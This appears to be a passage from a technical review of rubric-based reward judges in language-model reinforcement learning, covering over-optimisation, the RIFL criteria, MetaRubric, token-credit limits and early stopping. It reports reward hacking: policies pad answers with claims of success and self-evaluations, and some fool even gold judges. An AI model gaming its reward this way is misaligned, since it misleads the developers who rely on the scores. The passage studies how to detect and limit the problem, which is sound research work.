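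These results show that mixed rewards train better policies, but not that they prevent over-optimisation. Peng and colleagues saw the reward rise fastest when a judge did all the checking, and suggest that the judge may be easier to exploit. They didn't track a gold judge's scores during training, so the faster rise may only reflect more lenient scoring.

The mixed reward also doesn't clearly protect general quality. With this reward, the Tülu 3 model's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, but the Tülu 3 model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained only on program checks fell to nearly the same score during training.

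The judge's written reasoning is the main computational burden. With QwQ-32B running on eight H800 processors, scoring took about 180 seconds per batch, or 80% of each training step. Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts. This smaller judge needed one processor and 120 seconds per batch, but the policy trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval, compared with 84.5% using QwQ-32B.

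### Training the judge and naming the tricks

He et al. leave all the checking to a judge model, so they have to make it harder to exploit. Their method, rubric-based instruction-following learning (RIFL), first trains a model to write rubrics, using several thousand written by experts. It then trains the judge to imitate experts' written verdicts on about 5,000 prompts, which raised its F1 from 0.52 to 0.66. Reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more prompts, which rewarded agreement with the experts, raised it to 0.73.

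RIFL also adds two criteria to every rubric, because the policy padded its responses with claims of success. One rules out artefacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires a complete response whose last sentence isn't cut off. RIFL uses all-or-nothing scoring, so failing either criterion reduces the reward to zero. If the reward were the share of criteria met, failing one of nine would lower it by only 11%.

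The full method raised Llama 4 Maverick's AdvancedIF score by 6.7 points and its score on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, from 37.4% to 40.3%. He and colleagues report no score for training without the two extra criteria, so the criteria's separate effect is unknown. Their evidence for the criteria is a pair of responses to a teacher who wanted five jokes about numbers. The policy trained with the criteria wrote five jokes, while the one trained without them also explained after each joke which requirements the joke met, then revised one joke and repeated the whole set.

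The paper describes the problem as fully addressed, but one example can't establish that. Such a criterion also works only against a trick that developers have already noticed.

### Updating the scorer as the policy changes

Ye and Benton tried several ways of updating a scorer with Opus's assessments of the policy's latest responses. The table shows how much of the improvement from training directly on Opus's scores each method achieved for short stories.

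| Scorer | Opus assessments used to build or update it | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with a fixed prompt, stopped at its best point | none | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B with a rubric rewritten each round | about 3,000 in total, including checks | up to 35% |
| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned each round | 3,000, then 1,500 per round | about 80% |
| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned each round | 9,000, then 4,500 per round | about 80% |
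| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned each round | 20,000, then 10,000 per round | 100% |

Rewriting the rubric helped only in the first round. Each new rubric was based on just ten assessed stories, while the expert did most of their work choosing between candidate rubrics and checking for over-optimisation. The reward averaged the scores from the three best rubrics, but the same model applied all three, so that model's weaknesses probably remained.

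Fine-tuning worked much better. With Claude Haiku 4.5 writing research plans, 3,000 assessments and 1,500 more per round were enough for the full improvement, about a tenth of what direct training needed. This is still a lot of work for a human expert. Updates also need to come early, because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse. They ran each method only once or twice, and training sometimes became unstable in later rounds.

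### Revising the rubric during training

A clearer rubric may fix some of a judge's mistakes without retraining it. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

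One test measured how often model graders give credit for a criterion that a response doesn't meet. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 responses that had each earned credit for a criterion, deleting everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

In MetaRubric, the judge gives each criterion separate scores for whether the response satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it with evidence, and only the lowest score counts. After each stage of training, the method gives up to 20% more weight to the types of criteria that the policy fails most often. A model also proposes clearer wording for a criterion, and the method accepts the change only if it improves agreement with reference verdicts on 20 held-out cases and a review finds that the requirement is unchanged.

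On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, MetaRubric beat GRPO with a fixed rubric by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points. It beat the best of three other policy-gradient methods by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and 0.2 points is one question out of 500. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, the results for Qwen3-4B were as follows.

| Training | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8 |
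| GRPO with the original rubric | 10.6 |
| Best other policy-gradient method | 13.3 |
| MetaRubric | 13.0 |
| MetaRubric without changes to wording or weights | 9.9 |
| New training run with MetaRubric's final rubric | 9.0 |

The rubric changes seem to matter, since without them the method did worse than GRPO. But the final rubric was almost useless for a new policy. Fan and Yoon suggest that each revision suits the errors the policy is making at the time.

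There are other reasons for caution. GPT-5.4-mini was the training judge and also proposed, reviewed and tested the revisions, so a mistake it makes consistently could pass every check. All the tasks are medical, and each result comes from one training run. Fan and Yoon don't give the total cost of the revisions. They report revising 4,727 HealthBench criteria, which is hard to reconcile with their limit of one proposal per stage unless that limit applies to each prompt separately.

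Putting more weight on selected criteria can also make results worse. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, a method that favoured the criteria with the most varied verdicts had a gold score of 27.0 late in training, compared with 28.2 when the weights were left unchanged.

### Limiting what one token can earn

When a method gives each token its own credit, limiting the range of the weights reduces the damage from a wrong label. DATC keeps every weight between a quarter and four times the normal value, so the update to a mislabelled token can be too large or too small but never goes against the direction set by the response's advantage.

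RTT halves the token credit before adding it to the GRPO advantage, but this doesn't cap the credit. If the discriminator marks a single token in a response of $T$ tokens, standardising gives that token a value of $\sqrt{T-1}$. With 1,000 tokens and three constraints, the token's credit changes by $0.5\times 31.6/3=5.3$, whereas a GRPO advantage can't exceed 2.65 in a group of eight. One false label in a long response can therefore outweigh the GRPO advantage for the whole response. Limiting the standardised values would prevent this.

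Limits on token credit cannot correct a wrong verdict on the whole response. Suppose four responses are judged on three constraints, and three responses meet one constraint each while the fourth meets two. Each of the first three has an advantage of −0.58. If the judge wrongly credits one of those three with a friendly tone, its advantage rises to +1.00. DATC would then reinforce every token in that response, and RTT would also reward the tokens it marks as relevant to friendliness. Fan and Yoon found such sign changes when they removed undeserved credit from recorded groups of responses.

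### Stopping when a gold judge's score falls

A developer can save the policy at regular intervals, have a gold judge rate its responses to held-out prompts, and keep the version with the highest rating. In one of Ye and Benton's procedures, Opus rates 100 responses every 50 steps, and training pauses if the average rating has fallen by at least one standard deviation. *Rubric Dropout* used 20-step intervals. Its gold judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, so it was affordable only for occasional checks.

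Stopping training at the right time can help more than dropout. With the full rubric, the best science score was 67.5, while the best dropout run averaged 57.4 late in training. But stopping can't improve on the best policy that training produces. With Ye and Benton's fixed-prompt scorer, even that policy achieved only 8% of the possible improvement on stories.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten responses, and compare how likely the same policy finds those responses with and without the rubric:

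$$\Delta=\text{average of }\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x,\text{rubric})}{\text{length of }y}.$$

The value $\Delta$ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same text without the rubric as it would with it. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference panel's score. With the weak judge, the training score was still at or near its highest at the end of the run. An error of 100 steps could matter, though, because the policy trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain within 250 steps of its peak.

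Choosing a version by its gold score makes that score too optimistic. If 30 saved versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 1 point, the top-scoring one would appear about 2 points better than it was. The 3-point difference between the best and late medical scores in *Rubric Dropout* could therefore be partly chance, but the 17-point difference in science is probably too large for chance to explain. A fair final test needs new prompts and preferably another judge. This matters even more if the developer has used the gold judge to choose between scorers, rubrics and training settings, because each choice favours whatever that judge overrates.

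A gold judge can also fail when no one uses it for selection. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checking, describes policies that were trained against reasoning judges and produced outputs that also fooled the gold judge. One of these policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark. A stopping rule based on the gold judge would have allowed training to continue.

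The gold judge should also rate some responses without the rubric, since a judge that only applies the rubric can't penalise problems the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues also had judges without a rubric rate the overall quality of their policies' responses on a seven-point scale, before and after training. Medical answers lost 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and still lost 0.95 after training with the strong judge.
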